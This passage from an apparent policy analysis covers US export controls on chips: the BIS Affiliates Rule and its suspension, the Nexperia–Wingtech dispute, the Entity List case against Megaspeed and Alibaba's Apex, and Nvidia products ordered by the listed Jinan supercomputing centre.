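A covered affiliate is subject to the same licence requirements and review policy as its listed owner. If it has several listed owners with different terms, the strictest terms apply, no matter how small a stake the owner subject to those terms holds.

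BIS illustrates this with an affiliate in which two listed firms hold 35 and 15 percent. The larger shareholder needs a licence for every item subject to the EAR, and BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial. The smaller shareholder needs a licence only for items on the control list, and BIS reviews applications case by case. The stricter terms apply to the affiliate, and would do so even if the shareholders swapped stakes. If the affiliate owns half of another company, the same terms apply to that company.

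The footnotes that extend an entry to foreign-made chips also apply to affiliates covered by the 50 percent rule. In a second example, two listed firms with different footnotes jointly own a company, and BIS applies both versions of the foreign direct product rule to it. The regulation requires only that "at least one" of the listed owners making up the 50 percent carry a footnote. On a plain reading, footnote 4, which matters most for AI chips, would apply to a whole company even if a footnote 4 firm owned 1 percent and a listed firm with no footnote owned 49 percent, though BIS does not discuss a case this extreme.

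### When a seller cannot find out who owns the buyer

Ownership is often secret, so BIS added a warning sign, Red Flag 29, to its guidance for exporters. It applies when a seller knows that a foreign customer has at least one owner that is listed or covered by the rule. The seller must then find out what percentage such owners hold. If it can't, it must apply for whatever licence the listed owner would need, unless a licence exception is available.

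This is stricter than an ordinary red flag, because a seller that cannot determine the size of the stake has to apply for a licence. The application has to name the listed owners, describe the search, and explain why it did not establish their share. If BIS then establishes that the stake is below half, it returns the application with a note that the sale needs no licence.

BIS enforces the rule on a strict-liability basis, so it can penalise a sale to a covered company even if the seller did not know who owned it. The seller's knowledge does affect the size of the penalty. BIS acknowledged that its screening list would no longer be exhaustive and pointed sellers to commercial firms that sell ownership data.

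Below 50 percent, a seller's duty is less clear, because BIS did not say how large a minority stake must be to count as a red flag. A careful seller who found a listed shareholder with 33 percent would therefore have to check whether other listed shareholders held another 17 percent.

An affiliate that thinks the rule treats it unfairly can ask the End-User Review Committee to amend its owner's entry. The committee may exclude one affiliate, or all of an owner's affiliates, if it decides they pose no significant risk of diverting goods to that owner. BIS expected 35 such requests a year across its lists. The committee must vote unanimously to amend an entry, so any one department on it can keep an affiliate restricted.

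BIS also softened the start. A temporary general licence allowed continued supply to covered affiliates in a group of allied countries, and to joint ventures with partners from the United States or those countries. It lasted about two months. (The notice gives its last day as 28 November 2025 in one place and 1 December in others.)

### Wingtech buys a Dutch chipmaker

Nexperia has its headquarters in Nijmegen and grew out of the semiconductor division of Philips. It makes transistors, diodes and similar parts, and ships more than 110 billion of them a year, according to Nexperia's *Update on company developments* (2025). These are not AI chips. In the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025), a letter to the lower house of the Dutch parliament, economic affairs minister Vincent Karremans called them "legacy" chips and contrasted them with AI and smartphone processors,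 which need the most advanced production methods. The case tests the ownership rule on a large foreign company but provides no direct evidence about AI processors.

Wingtech bought Nexperia in stages between 2018 and 2020 for more than 30 billion yuan (about $4.5 billion), according to Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026). Wingtech was not on the Entity List then, but being listed would not have stopped the purchase, because the list restricts the supply of goods, software and technology, not the purchase of shares in a foreign company. Under the older standard, a foreign company that a listed firm acquires also keeps its access to American goods, as long as it acts on its own behalf.

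Governments that object to such acquisitions have to use their own investment laws. Britain used its law to order Nexperia to sell the Newport Wafer Fab, a Welsh chip factory that Nexperia had bought in 2021. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis, in *Dutch and German Regulators Scrutinize Nexperia Transactions Amid US Export Pressures* (2025), BIS cited a risk of diversion to Chinese military users when it listed Wingtech in December 2024. The listing did not cover Nexperia because it was a separate Dutch company.

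Some of Nexperia's managers had expected trouble and asked the Dutch economic affairs ministry in late 2023 to help the company gain recognition as Dutch, according to van Gerven (2025), in *Dutch government intervened to safeguard continuity of Nexperia*. Just Auto's *Wingtech demands control of Nexperia* reported that court filings also describe a restructuring plan for early 2025 meant to keep Nexperia itself off the Entity List. Van Gerven writes that Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, who also founded and controls Wingtech, resisted such measures.

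In June 2025, American officials told Dutch officials that it was a problem that Nexperia's Chinese owner was still its chief executive, and that it was "almost certain that the CEO will have to be replaced". This account comes from minutes that a Dutch court later cited and that Dutch News' *US officials had warned about "problematic" Nexperia in June* (2025) quoted. A CNN report carried by KION quotes more of the sentence, which says that the replacement was needed for Nexperia "to qualify for the exemption from the entity list". The same court document shows that the Dutch ministry had told Nexperia about a possible 50 percent rule.

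Replacing Zhang as chief executive, as the US requested, would have weakened Wingtech's control of Nexperia and could have helped Nexperia's case for an exclusion. But it could not have taken the company below the threshold, because the rule is based only on share ownership and Wingtech would still have owned all the shares. The threat of the rule seems to have given US officials leverage over Nexperia's management more than three months before BIS published it.

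### Two weeks in autumn 2025

The main events then followed within a fortnight:

- **29 September:** The Affiliates Rule took effect and covered Nexperia as a wholly owned subsidiary of Wingtech.
- **30 September:** Karremans invoked the Goods Availability Act, a law for national emergencies, and gave himself power to block decisions that could harm Nexperia's production in Europe.
- **1 October:** Several Nexperia directors asked the Enterprise Chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, which hears disputes over company management, to investigate.
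- **4 October:** China's commerce ministry restricted exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations.
- **7 October:** After an emergency hearing, the court found provisional reasons to doubt Nexperia's management, suspended Zhang and put nearly all the voting rights under an independent administrator.

The Netherlands had last invoked the act in 1952, according to the Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025). Karremans told the Dutch House of Representatives that Zhang had been moving production equipment, money and intellectual property out of Nexperia to a foreign company he controlled and largely owned. There were also plans to close or shrink Nexperia's European sites once the transfer had gone far enough. Wingtech has denied the allegations of mismanagement.

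If Karremans's account is right, the transfers were close to what BIS feared from affiliates of listed firms. But the Affiliates Rule might not have covered the receiving company, because it was outside the Nexperia group and Zhang's personal shareholding would count towards the 50 percent only if he were on a relevant list himself.

### What caused the chip shortages

The Affiliates Rule cannot have caused the shortages directly, because it restricts what others may supply to Nexperia and does not prevent a carmaker from buying Nexperia's chips. The rule also had little time to affect Nexperia's supplies. Nexperia counted on a 60-day grace period and said it had prepared well enough to keep operating. BIS suspended the rule before the grace period ended.

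China's measure restricted goods leaving Nexperia's plants in China. Nexperia makes most of its silicon wafers in Germany and Britain and ships them to Asia, where workers cut, package and test the chips. The head of its Chinese business told Yicai Global that about 70 percent of the company's shipments came from a single plant in Dongguan before the dispute (*Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*, 2026). Blocking exports from China therefore cut off most of the finished chips, including many made from European wafers.

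Nexperia described the Chinese notice as an export ban. Karremans, reporting what Beijing had told him, described a licensing requirement for deliveries from the Chinese sites. He wrote that uncertainty about the licences and long waits for them had caused shortages at Nexperia's customers and stopped production at some of them, while the plants in Malaysia and the Philippines kept delivering as usual. His account is good evidence that the Chinese measure was the immediate cause of the shortages, although it comes from a party to the dispute.

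Early press reports put more of the responsibility on the Dutch. Mishra (2025), in *European vehicle production at risk after Nexperia governance dispute*, linked the carmakers' worries to the Dutch order. But the order did not restrict deliveries, and Karremans wrote that Nexperia's production and exports could and had to continue under it. The Dutch measures probably did provoke Beijing's block, which the Associated Press (2025) presents as a response to them.

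The Affiliates Rule's part in provoking the Dutch measures is harder to judge. Van Gerven notes that the ministry acted one day after it became clear that the US restrictions would cover Nexperia, and the minutes from June show that the Dutch knew what Washington wanted. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia* says that in February 2026 the court found signs that Zhang had changed Nexperia's strategy without internal consultation "under the threat of upcoming sanctions". The court also found signs that he had stopped honouring agreements with the ministry.

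The Dutch government cites the transfers, not American pressure, as its reason for the order, but confirms that it was trying to secure Nexperia's exemption from the rule. The rule most likely escalated an existing conflict. It immediately made Chinese ownership a greater liability for a company whose European managers and Chinese owner already disagreed about how to respond. Whether the Dutch would have stepped in anyway a few months later depends on how far the transfers had gone, and much of the evidence on that is confidential.

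### Nexperia in late 2026

The trade part of the crisis eased fairly quickly. On 1 November 2025 the United States and China announced arrangements for Nexperia's exports from China to resume, and Chinese officials began granting permission to individual companies. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November, though Nexperia still has to tell him when it moves equipment or know-how between sites.

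The company itself has split. On 11 February 2026, the court ordered a full investigation and kept Zhang suspended (ClickOrlando, *Dutch court orders investigation into chipmaker Nexperia and upholds Chinese CEO's suspension*, 2026). The court said a rift between the Chinese divisions and those in Europe and Southeast Asia had badly disrupted production. By September the Chinese business had largely rebuilt its own supply chain and restarted the Dongguan plant. The rest of Nexperia is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines and at outside manufacturers.

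Each side is also suing the other. Wingtech sued in Dongguan in May for 8 billion yuan and the return of control, and by August the court had frozen about 2.1 billion yuan of assets. In November, Nexperia sued Wingtech, Zhang and two Chinese units in Amsterdam for $2 billion, alleging that they had built a competing supply chain (Li, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*, 2026; *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, 2026). Wingtech rejects the claim. Wingtech's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was 93 percent lower than a year earlier.

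On 11 November 2026 the Enterprise Chamber confirmed that the officials it had appointed to run Nexperia may look for long-term solutions, and ordered Wingtech not to obstruct them. Wingtech says the fines could reach €300 million, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). The officials now plan to find out whether investors would take a majority or minority stake. Wingtech intends to appeal and argues that the ruling has no legal effect in China.

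A week before the ruling, Wingtech had told the Shanghai Stock Exchange that the officials preferred a plan called "Two Circles", under which Wingtech would keep the Chinese companies and outside investors would take control of the rest, leaving Wingtech with a minority stake. Wingtech called this expropriation. The officials accuse Wingtech of misrepresenting confidential talks, and say they have made no decision to reduce its ownership and are not currently trying to divide the company.

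If Wingtech has described the plan correctly, it would also take the non-Chinese part of Nexperia outside the Affiliates Rule, because Wingtech would own less than 50 percent and no other listed shareholder would make up the difference. The officials do not give this as their reason, but they cite "export controls and other policies" in several countries as a reason not to return control to Wingtech.

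The court's measures removed Wingtech's votes, but the court says the shares still belong to Wingtech's subsidiary, Yuching Holding. BIS has stated that the Affiliates Rule concerns "only ... ownership and not control". If the rule returned now, it would therefore presumably still cover Nexperia, even though Wingtech cannot run the company. Selling Nexperia might be the surest way to take it outside the rule.

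### The argument over the rule

Part of BIS's argument for the rule is its own workload. It had repeatedly had to publish new rules to name affiliates of listed firms, and those firms could still create more. For example, BIS listed six Inspur subsidiaries in March 2025, two years after it listed their parent. An automatic rule would have covered every foreign subsidiary at least half owned by Inspur as soon as Inspur was listed, including any set up later.

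The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), whose members account for almost all of the US chip industry's revenue, made the fullest case against the rule in comments to BIS. Its members stand to lose sales, but several of its points are strong.

The association also objected to the rule's scale. The Entity List has more than 3,000 parties, the military list has about 400, and the relevant Treasury programmes add over 13,000. The association estimated that the rule would in effect add thousands of companies to these lists, and possibly tens of thousands, including many in harmless lines of business. Most of what these companies buy is ordinary, and foreign competitors would supply it, so the association believed American firms would lose sales without the rule denying the affiliates much.

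BIS answers that the committee can exclude affiliates that pose no real risk. It also expected the rule to produce only about 245 more licence applications a year. That seems low given the association's estimate, since even 10,000 newly covered companies would mean roughly one application for every 40 of them. BIS may have thought that few affiliates buy anything subject to the EAR. It seems at least as likely that most sellers would drop the customer rather than apply for a licence they would probably be refused, and BIS's figure would not include those lost sales.

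BIS also argued that the rule should be fairly easy to apply because companies already check for 50 percent ownership under Treasury sanctions. The association replied that export controls reach further, even with the same threshold. Treasury sanctions mainly bind US persons, whereas export controls follow an American product through resales between foreign companies. A distributor in Thailand that has never had to study Treasury sanctions would have to investigate its customers' shareholders or stop handling American parts, and the association expected many such distributors to stop.

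On the burden of compliance, the association pointed out that commercial ownership databases disagree, so two careful sellers could reach opposite conclusions about the same buyer. These tools were also poor at adding up the stakes of several listed owners. The association asked for at least 60 more days and for guidance on how often sellers must check again, because a buyer's ownership can change after the first sale. BIS had conceded that compliance might take more time and resources than checking names, but it regarded this as work companies should be doing anyway.

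The association's most serious objection is that BIS gave no examples of an affiliate diverting goods to its listed owner. It proposed that BIS apply the ownership test only to listed firms with evidence of diversion against them, and mark their entries with a footnote. This would spare many harmless subsidiaries. But officials would again have to discover a diversion before they could restrict the company responsible, which is the weakness BIS wanted to remove.

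BIS also asked for comments on whether the threshold should be lower than 50 percent, and noted that the committee can already list an individual company below it. A lower threshold would cover more affiliates in which a listed firm has real influence, but sellers would have to trace many more small shareholdings. Any fixed threshold also gives a listed firm a reason to sell just enough shares to fall below it, a possibility the association raised. BIS's remaining defence against this is the ban on knowingly dealing with a front company, and enforcing that ban requires evidence about conduct.

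The Affiliates Rule would matter less for advanced AI chips than for ordinary servers, memory and networking equipment, which a listed firm's foreign subsidiary can often buy freely today. Advanced chips already need a licence for China whoever the buyer is, and BIS also controls some sales based on where the buyer's parent company is headquartered.

### A suspension tied to rare earths

BIS suspended the rule for one year from 10 November 2025. Its notice in the Federal Register (2025) does not mention China and gives no reason beyond a promise to keep evaluating the national security interests involved. BIS stated that it had not considered the public comments in making the decision. The chip industry got a far longer delay than it had requested, but apparently not because of its arguments.

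The explanation is the trade dispute with China. In October 2025 China sharply widened its export controls on rare earths, metals needed for magnets and electronics. According to the CNN report, Washington's decision to broaden its own restrictions had angered Beijing. President Trump and President Xi then met in South Korea, and both governments paused their measures for a year. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026), a Reuters report, describes the Chinese pause.

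The extensions are better evidence of the link than either government's explanation. On 5 November 2026, BIS filed a notice extending its suspension to 10 January 2027, again without giving a reason. Four days later, China extended its own pause to the same date. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) treats the American extension as part of the truce, and the matching end dates make any other reading difficult.

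The rule has thus become a bargaining tool. BIS introduced it because it judged unlisted affiliates to be a security risk, and nothing in the notices suggests that it has changed its mind. Whether the rule returns now seems to depend mainly on what China offers in exchange and on how much American manufacturers need Chinese rare earths. The two governments were negotiating a lasting trade deal, and Trump was due to meet Xi again in Shenzhen in late November 2026.

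If BIS does not extend the suspension again, the rule will take effect again in January without the temporary licence for affiliates in allied countries, which expired in 2025. BIS's latest notice includes no replacement. Nexperia's suppliers would immediately need a licence to sell it American goods, unless the committee had excluded the company or Wingtech had sold more than half of its shares in Nexperia to unlisted buyers.

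## Megaspeed and Alibaba's Apex: listing the buyers after the chips were delivered

While the Affiliates Rule is suspended, BIS must name each company it wants to restrict. On 23 November 2026 it named seven in Southeast Asia. One was Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that received Nvidia servers from Aivres, Inspur's renamed American affiliate. Another was Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba that had paid Megaspeed a large sum in advance. Megaspeed had begun importing Nvidia hardware more than two years earlier, so the case is a good test of what a listing can do about chips already delivered.

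### Where Megaspeed came from and who paid for the chips

Megaspeed grew out of 7Road, a Chinese online-games company. BIS gives "7Road International Pte. Ltd." as an alias in Megaspeed's Entity List entry. "Pte. Ltd." marks a private company in Singapore, so this is most likely Megaspeed's former name. Unlike the change from Inspur Systems to Aivres, this change did not follow a listing. A supplier that screened for either name before November 2026 would not have found it on the list.

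Megaspeed is a neocloud, a company that buys servers full of AI chips and rents out the computing power. Such companies usually want a guaranteed customer before they order, and Megaspeed had Alibaba. *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises the Singapore corporate records that Bloomberg found. Apex dates from July 2023 and signed a service agreement with Megaspeed in January 2024. On 18 June 2024 it paid Megaspeed up to nearly $474 million in advance, and Megaspeed offered shares in its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, as collateral. A person close to Alibaba told Bloomberg that the agreement let Megaspeed rent computing power to Alibaba and that the payment was a deposit.

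Megaspeed's Nvidia imports began within a week of the payment, according to customs records. The timing strongly suggests that Apex's commitment prompted the purchases, much as Indosat agreed to buy its racks only once it had a major client. It doesn't show that anyone intended the hardware for China. A company can rent out machines only if it keeps them where it can run them, which is slight evidence against smuggling, though it could rent out some machines and sell others.

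### Two totals for the same buyer

In 2025 The New York Times put Megaspeed's purchases of Nvidia products at about $2 billion. C4ADS, a Washington research group, cites press reports that put the company's imports at $4.6 billion for 2022 to 2025, and the two figures could both be correct.

The trade seems to have lasted for less time than the period C4ADS gives. If the customs records are complete, Megaspeed imported no Nvidia chips before late June 2024, and the whole $4.6 billion arrived in about 18 months. The Times published its total before the end of 2025, so that total can't include the last deliveries of the year. But those deliveries probably don't explain the whole $2.6 billion gap, because Nvidia says it stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025.

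Differences in the data may explain much of the rest. The Times used ImportGenius, while Bloomberg used Big Trade Data, and trade-data companies don't all cover the same ports and countries. The totals may also cover slightly different things. C4ADS calls Megaspeed a "chip importer", but its figure is for Nvidia hardware, and the declared price of a server includes memory, networking parts and the assembler's margin.

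Aivres supplied most of what the Times counted, or more than $1 billion. If it supplied the same share of the $4.6 billion, it sold Megaspeed more than $2.3 billion of technology, over 40 percent of the $5.6 billion it exported to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026. Nobody has published evidence that the share stayed the same, so the $1 billion figure is safer.

### Seventeen months from inspection to listing

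The Department of Justice (2026) published most of the official dates in a joint statement with the Commerce Department. The statement's web page is dated 17 November, but The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) gives the release date as the 16th.

| Event | Date | Time until the listing |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce opens an investigation | 2024 (no month given) | 23 to 35 months |
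| Commerce asks Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed | May 2025 | About 18 months |
| Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list; BIS agents and Singapore officers carry out an end-use check | June 2025 | About 17 months |
| Commerce and Justice issue their joint statement | 17 November 2026 | 6 days |
| BIS lists seven companies | 23 November 2026 | None |

According to the joint statement, Commerce opened the investigation after it found suspicious activity while monitoring for chip diversion. If that activity was the Nvidia imports, the investigation began no earlier than late June 2024, and the delay was at most 29 months.

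Nvidia's decision in June 2025 cut Megaspeed off from its most important supplier, but it was a private decision, so other companies could still lawfully supply Megaspeed with goods that needed no licence. BIS could have restricted those sales through unpublished notices to individual suppliers, and may have done so. The published import totals are not broken down by month, so how much hardware reached Megaspeed during the 17 months is unknown.

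Accounts differ on the reasons for the delay. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a New York Times report on the investigation. In August 2025, Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, emailed the BIS agents, saying that Jeff Kessler, a senior Commerce official, had given Nvidia permission to contact them. The agents declined a meeting and forwarded the emails to Kessler, who told them to keep handling the case by the book. Some officials still feared that the contact could taint the case, and the Justice Department asked Commerce to pause its work.

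The headline attributes the pause to Nvidia's lawyer, but according to this account, prosecutors requested it. The joint statement mentions neither the emails nor a pause. It presents the change as an ordinary handover, in which the Justice Department "took the lead role in the criminal investigation" after the June check.

A criminal investigation does not by itself explain why BIS left Megaspeed off the list. Prosecutors sometimes want to avoid alerting a suspect, but Megaspeed had known of the inquiry since June 2025, when agents came to its office and interviewed its chief executive. The End-User Review Committee can also add a company by majority vote, without proof of a crime.

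That majority may have existed for some time. *US blacklists Megaspeed* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Senator Pete Ricketts as saying that the Departments of State, Treasury and War (the administration's name for Defense) had supported the listing and that Commerce still owed Congress an explanation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that four departments had wanted it for months, but "commerce has the pen". Commerce chairs the committee, and BIS issues the rules. If Ricketts and Bessent are right, Commerce could hold up a listing that most of the other departments wanted. Both men are parties to the dispute, however, and Commerce denies a report that Bessent confronted its secretary at the White House about the delay.

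BIS was also hardly using the Entity List at the time. 日本時事新聞's *米商務省、Megaspeedなど7社をエンティティリストに 東南アジア経由の先端半導体の転用を警戒* (2026) looked at the titles of the 14 BIS rules that the Federal Register had published in 2026. Only two, both from August, concerned the Entity List. One removed a Turkish company and the other removed two addresses of a Hong Kong company. A general reluctance to list anyone, perhaps connected with the trade truce that put the Affiliates Rule on hold, would explain part of the delay without any special treatment of Megaspeed or Nvidia.

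### Seven names, several shared addresses

BIS filed the rule, Federal Register document 2026-23999, on 23 November. It took effect that day, and the Federal Register published it two days later. For all seven companies, BIS requires a licence for every item subject to the EAR and reviews applications with a presumption of denial. The rule therefore covers ordinary parts and software as well as semiconductors, and BIS can still grant a licence, whereas *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal* (Revell, 2026) describes a ban on American-made semiconductors.

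| Company | Country heading | Details in the entry | Connection reported elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed International Pte. Ltd. | Singapore | Aliases include 7Road International Pte. Ltd. | Imported the Nvidia hardware |
| Swiftdata Pte. Ltd. | Singapore | No alias | Now owns Megaspeed |
| Apex Enterprise Solutions (Singapore) Private Limited | Singapore | Alias: Apex | Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed customer |
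| Speedmatrix Sdn. Bhd. | Malaysia | Alias: Speedmatrix | Wholly owned by Megaspeed |
| PT Megaspeed International | Malaysia | Same three addresses as Speedmatrix | Malaysia disputes the country |
| MSFusion Sdn. Bhd. | Malaysia | A unit in the same complex as Speedmatrix | None established |
| Megaspeed (Thailand) Co., Ltd. | Thailand | Same two 7Road aliases as the Singapore company | Shares Megaspeed's name |

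BIS did not describe any ownership ties among the seven or name Apex's parent. However, Speedmatrix and PT Megaspeed International share unit B0342 in Eko Galleria, a commercial complex in Johor, and MSFusion has unit B0341. A shared address is weak evidence of common control, but it is a standard red flag, and a seller who compared the addresses could have seen the connection before the listing.

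Apex belongs to Alibaba, and its known connection with Megaspeed is the service agreement and the deposit. BIS therefore listed a customer along with its supplier. Some reports call the other six companies Megaspeed's affiliates, which is misleading in Apex's case. Apex may be the first part of Alibaba that the US has listed, according to Bloomberg.

The Entity List may be wrong to place PT Megaspeed International under Malaysia. Malaysia's trade ministry says its records show only Speedmatrix and MSFusion as Malaysian, and that it has no record of PT Megaspeed running or renting data-centre space there, according to 蕃新聞's *美列7家實體清單、3家在馬來西亞，馬方只認2家* (2026). The ministry is probably right, because "PT" is the Indonesian abbreviation for a limited company and Indonesian customs recorded some of the first Nvidia imports. A listing applies to the legal entity wherever it operates, so the company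 would still be covered, but the error could confuse a seller who screens customers by country.

BIS also let some goods reach the seven companies on the old terms until 23 December. This applied to goods that were already aboard a carrier under a firm order on 23 November and had previously needed no licence or qualified for a licence exception.

### A listing based on risk

BIS said it listed the seven companies because of a "significant risk" that they are, or will become, involved in diverting advanced computing goods to unauthorised users or uses. As Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) stresses, this is not a finding that diversion took place. BIS did not identify any shipment, chip model or unauthorised user.

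The legal standard set out in the Federal Register also covers companies that have already acted against US interests, so BIS could have gone further. It chose the ground that is easiest to support. BIS may have had no good evidence of actual diversion, or it may have had some and not wanted to publish it during a criminal investigation, and its choice of words is poor evidence for either explanation.

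American prosecutors have not announced charges against Megaspeed. Police in Singapore found no offence, according to The Straits Times, although investigations there continue. Claims that people connected with Megaspeed worked for Chinese intelligence are unproven, and BIS did not rely on them.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with US export controls. Before the listing, it had said that press reports about its business lacked verifiable evidence and that it had hired outside lawyers to investigate them. Outsiders cannot easily test this denial, because trade records do not show whether a server stayed where it arrived.

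Alibaba called the listing of Apex "erroneous because Apex has never diverted advanced computing chips subject to US export restrictions". Caixin's *美国将Megaspeed等东南亚公司加入出口管制黑名单 其中一家与阿里关联* (2026) reports a similar answer. Alibaba says it will use every legal avenue to protect its rights and reputation. Its denial does not fully answer BIS's point, because the committee can judge that a company poses a risk of diverting chips even if it has never done so. To get Apex removed, Alibaba would need to persuade every member of the committee.

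The reply also does not deny that Alibaba rented computing power from Megaspeed. There was no need to deny it, since renting chips in Southeast Asia was generally lawful when Apex signed the agreement. If Apex only rented computing power, it did not divert any chips, though its deposit may have paid for chips that the US government did not want Chinese companies to use. According to Bloomberg, it was unclear why Commerce had listed the company.

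### Chips that are already installed

A listing does not oblige Megaspeed to return its hardware or switch it off. The licence requirement applies to exports, re-exports and in-country transfers, and keeping a server in its rack with the same user is none of these. If someone supplied the server unlawfully, General Prohibition 10 may forbid others to service or deal in it once they know about the violation. But a listing based on risk does not establish that any particular server was supplied unlawfully, so a landlord or repair firm would not know this from the listing alone.

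The listing affects maintenance most. Replacement processors, power supplies, cables and software now need a licence if they are subject to the EAR. Stanciuc notes that listed firms struggle to get spare parts and updates for equipment they already run. A data centre can still repair machines with parts from broken ones, or buy foreign-made parts that fall outside the EAR, so its computing capacity would probably decline over several years rather than stop.

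Megaspeed might prefer to sell the machines. The listing does not restrict it as a seller, so a sale to an unlisted company would not need a licence because of the listing, but it might well need one because of the chips. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November, requires a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia or Thailand, or to transfer them within those countries. The rule exempts buyers with an American parent if they meet reporting requirements. Sending the machines to China already required a licence.

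The listing has even less direct effect on the rental agreement, because the Entity List restricts what sellers may ship to Apex but does not control payments or remote use. As far as the published records show, Apex rented computing power and bought no hardware, so its known business with Megaspeed is largely unaffected. The 19 November rule does address renting, by requiring a licence for chips going to data centres that supply large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. Machines that arrived earlier appear to fall outside the rule unless they are moved or transferred.

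If Megaspeed defaulted and Apex took the Speedmatrix shares pledged as collateral, Alibaba would own part or all of a company that holds advanced servers, without anyone moving the servers. The Entity List doesn't restrict buying shares, though the change of ownership would at least make it harder to obtain licences for new equipment. Whether Apex still has a claim on the shares is not public.

Malaysia may affect the installed chips more than the listing does. *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports* (Tan, 2026) reports that Speedmatrix rents space in Malaysian data centres and brings in its own servers and chips. It therefore depends on the data centres' operators for power, cooling and network connections. The day after the listing, the Malaysian government said it would advise data centres not to host, lease space to or serve any of the seven companies,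 according to The Star's *Malaysia tells data centres to cut off firms on US blacklist* (2026). The country's investment agency will notify every operator, according to Faisal's *Malaysia Tells Data Centres to Shun Seven US-Blacklisted Firms* (2026).

This is advice, not an order, but few operators who want to keep buying American chips are likely to ignore it. An operator that ended Speedmatrix's lease could stop the machines within days, something the US licence requirement cannot do. Speedmatrix would then have to find another host, sell the machines or leave them idle. Taking them abroad would require a US licence and, since July 2025, a Malaysian permit for high-performance American AI chips.

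All of this assumes that the chips are still in Malaysia. AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade ministry is working with customs to find out whether chips the two companies imported later left the country. The ministry had visited data centres where Speedmatrix was a tenant, but it describes the visits as routine monitoring and says it never cleared either company. It had published no result by late November. The listing cannot bring back any chips that have already gone to China.

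### Owners and affiliates that BIS did not name

When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) listed Swiftdata, it restricted Megaspeed's parent but not any other companies that Swiftdata may own. Any such companies can still receive goods that need no licence for their country, if they are acting on their own behalf. If BIS lets the suspension of the Affiliates Rule end on 10 January 2027, the restrictions will extend to every foreign company in which the seven listed entities together own at least half, including any formed after November.

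Even then, the listing would not cover Alibaba, because the rule does not extend a listing to a parent or the parent's other subsidiaries. Another Alibaba company would face licence requirements because of the chips or its Chinese parent, but not because of Apex's listing.

C4ADS tried to identify the people who ultimately own Megaspeed. Using corporate data, it found a "web of ultimate beneficial owners" who "may have ties" to China. An ultimate beneficial owner is a person who owns or profits from a company, directly or through other companies. C4ADS treats opaque ownership of this kind as one of three pathways through which restricted chips "likely" reach Chinese users. It is fairly confident about the pathway in general, but less sure that Megaspeed's owners have ties to China.

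American rules already required a licence for some advanced chips when the buyer's ultimate parent had its headquarters in China, even if the buyer was in Singapore. If Megaspeed had such a parent, selling it those chips without a licence could have been unlawful from the start, even without a listing. But "ties" to China could mean only that an owner had Chinese nationality or business contacts, which would not be enough to trigger the requirement. Megaspeed's origins in 7Road make a continuing Chinese interest more plausible, but they do not establish who owned it when the servers arrived.

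## Listed institutions in China and the resellers that supply them

BIS listed Megaspeed after its chips had arrived, but the supercomputing centre in Jinan, a city in eastern China, had already been on the Entity List for five years when it ordered Nvidia products under its own name in June 2026. Anyone could see that the sale needed a licence without tracing shareholders or comparing addresses. If listing a company can control where hardware ends up, it should work on a buyer like this.

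### The Jinan order

The Entity List includes the National Supercomputing Center Jinan, with Shandong Computing Center as an alias. BIS added it in April 2021 along with six other Chinese supercomputing and chip organisations, which it accused of acquiring American goods for military users and weapons programmes.

Radio Free Asia, a US-funded broadcaster, found an order for Nvidia products by the US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center on China's government procurement website (*US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products*, 2026). Qiyuan Jiasu (Tianjin) Technology won the order at 148,500 yuan (about $22,000), according to a result notice of 17 June. The notice listed two products, "RTX5090" and "DGXSPark", and gave the quantity only as "one batch". At that price, the batch was probably a handful of cards and desktop machines.

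A listed institution could advertise such a purchase without admitting to a breach of Chinese law. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips, even post-Washington export controls* notes that China did not prohibit buying or using the chips that Washington had restricted.

The order is tiny, but it is informative because different controls apply to the two products. The RTX 5090 is a graphics card, and sending the standard version to anyone in China requires a licence. Nvidia also designed weaker versions for the Chinese market, the RTX 5090 D and D v2, and the notice doesn't make clear which version the centre ordered. The DGX Spark is a desktop AI computer that Nvidia offers to ordinary customers through its Chinese website. For that machine, the listing is the only thing that stands between the centre and a lawful purchase. (This assumes that the machine is subject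 to the EAR.)

A DGX Spark could therefore have reached a Chinese reseller legally. The violation would have come only when the reseller passed it to the centre. The notice doesn't rule out a licence, but BIS reviews applications for this centre with a presumption of denial, so it is unlikely that anyone had one. The sale could have happened without Nvidia knowing. An analyst at DSET, a Taiwanese research institute, told Radio Free Asia's Mandarin service that the system still relies heavily on companies policing themselves.

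### A supplier that resembles a listed firm

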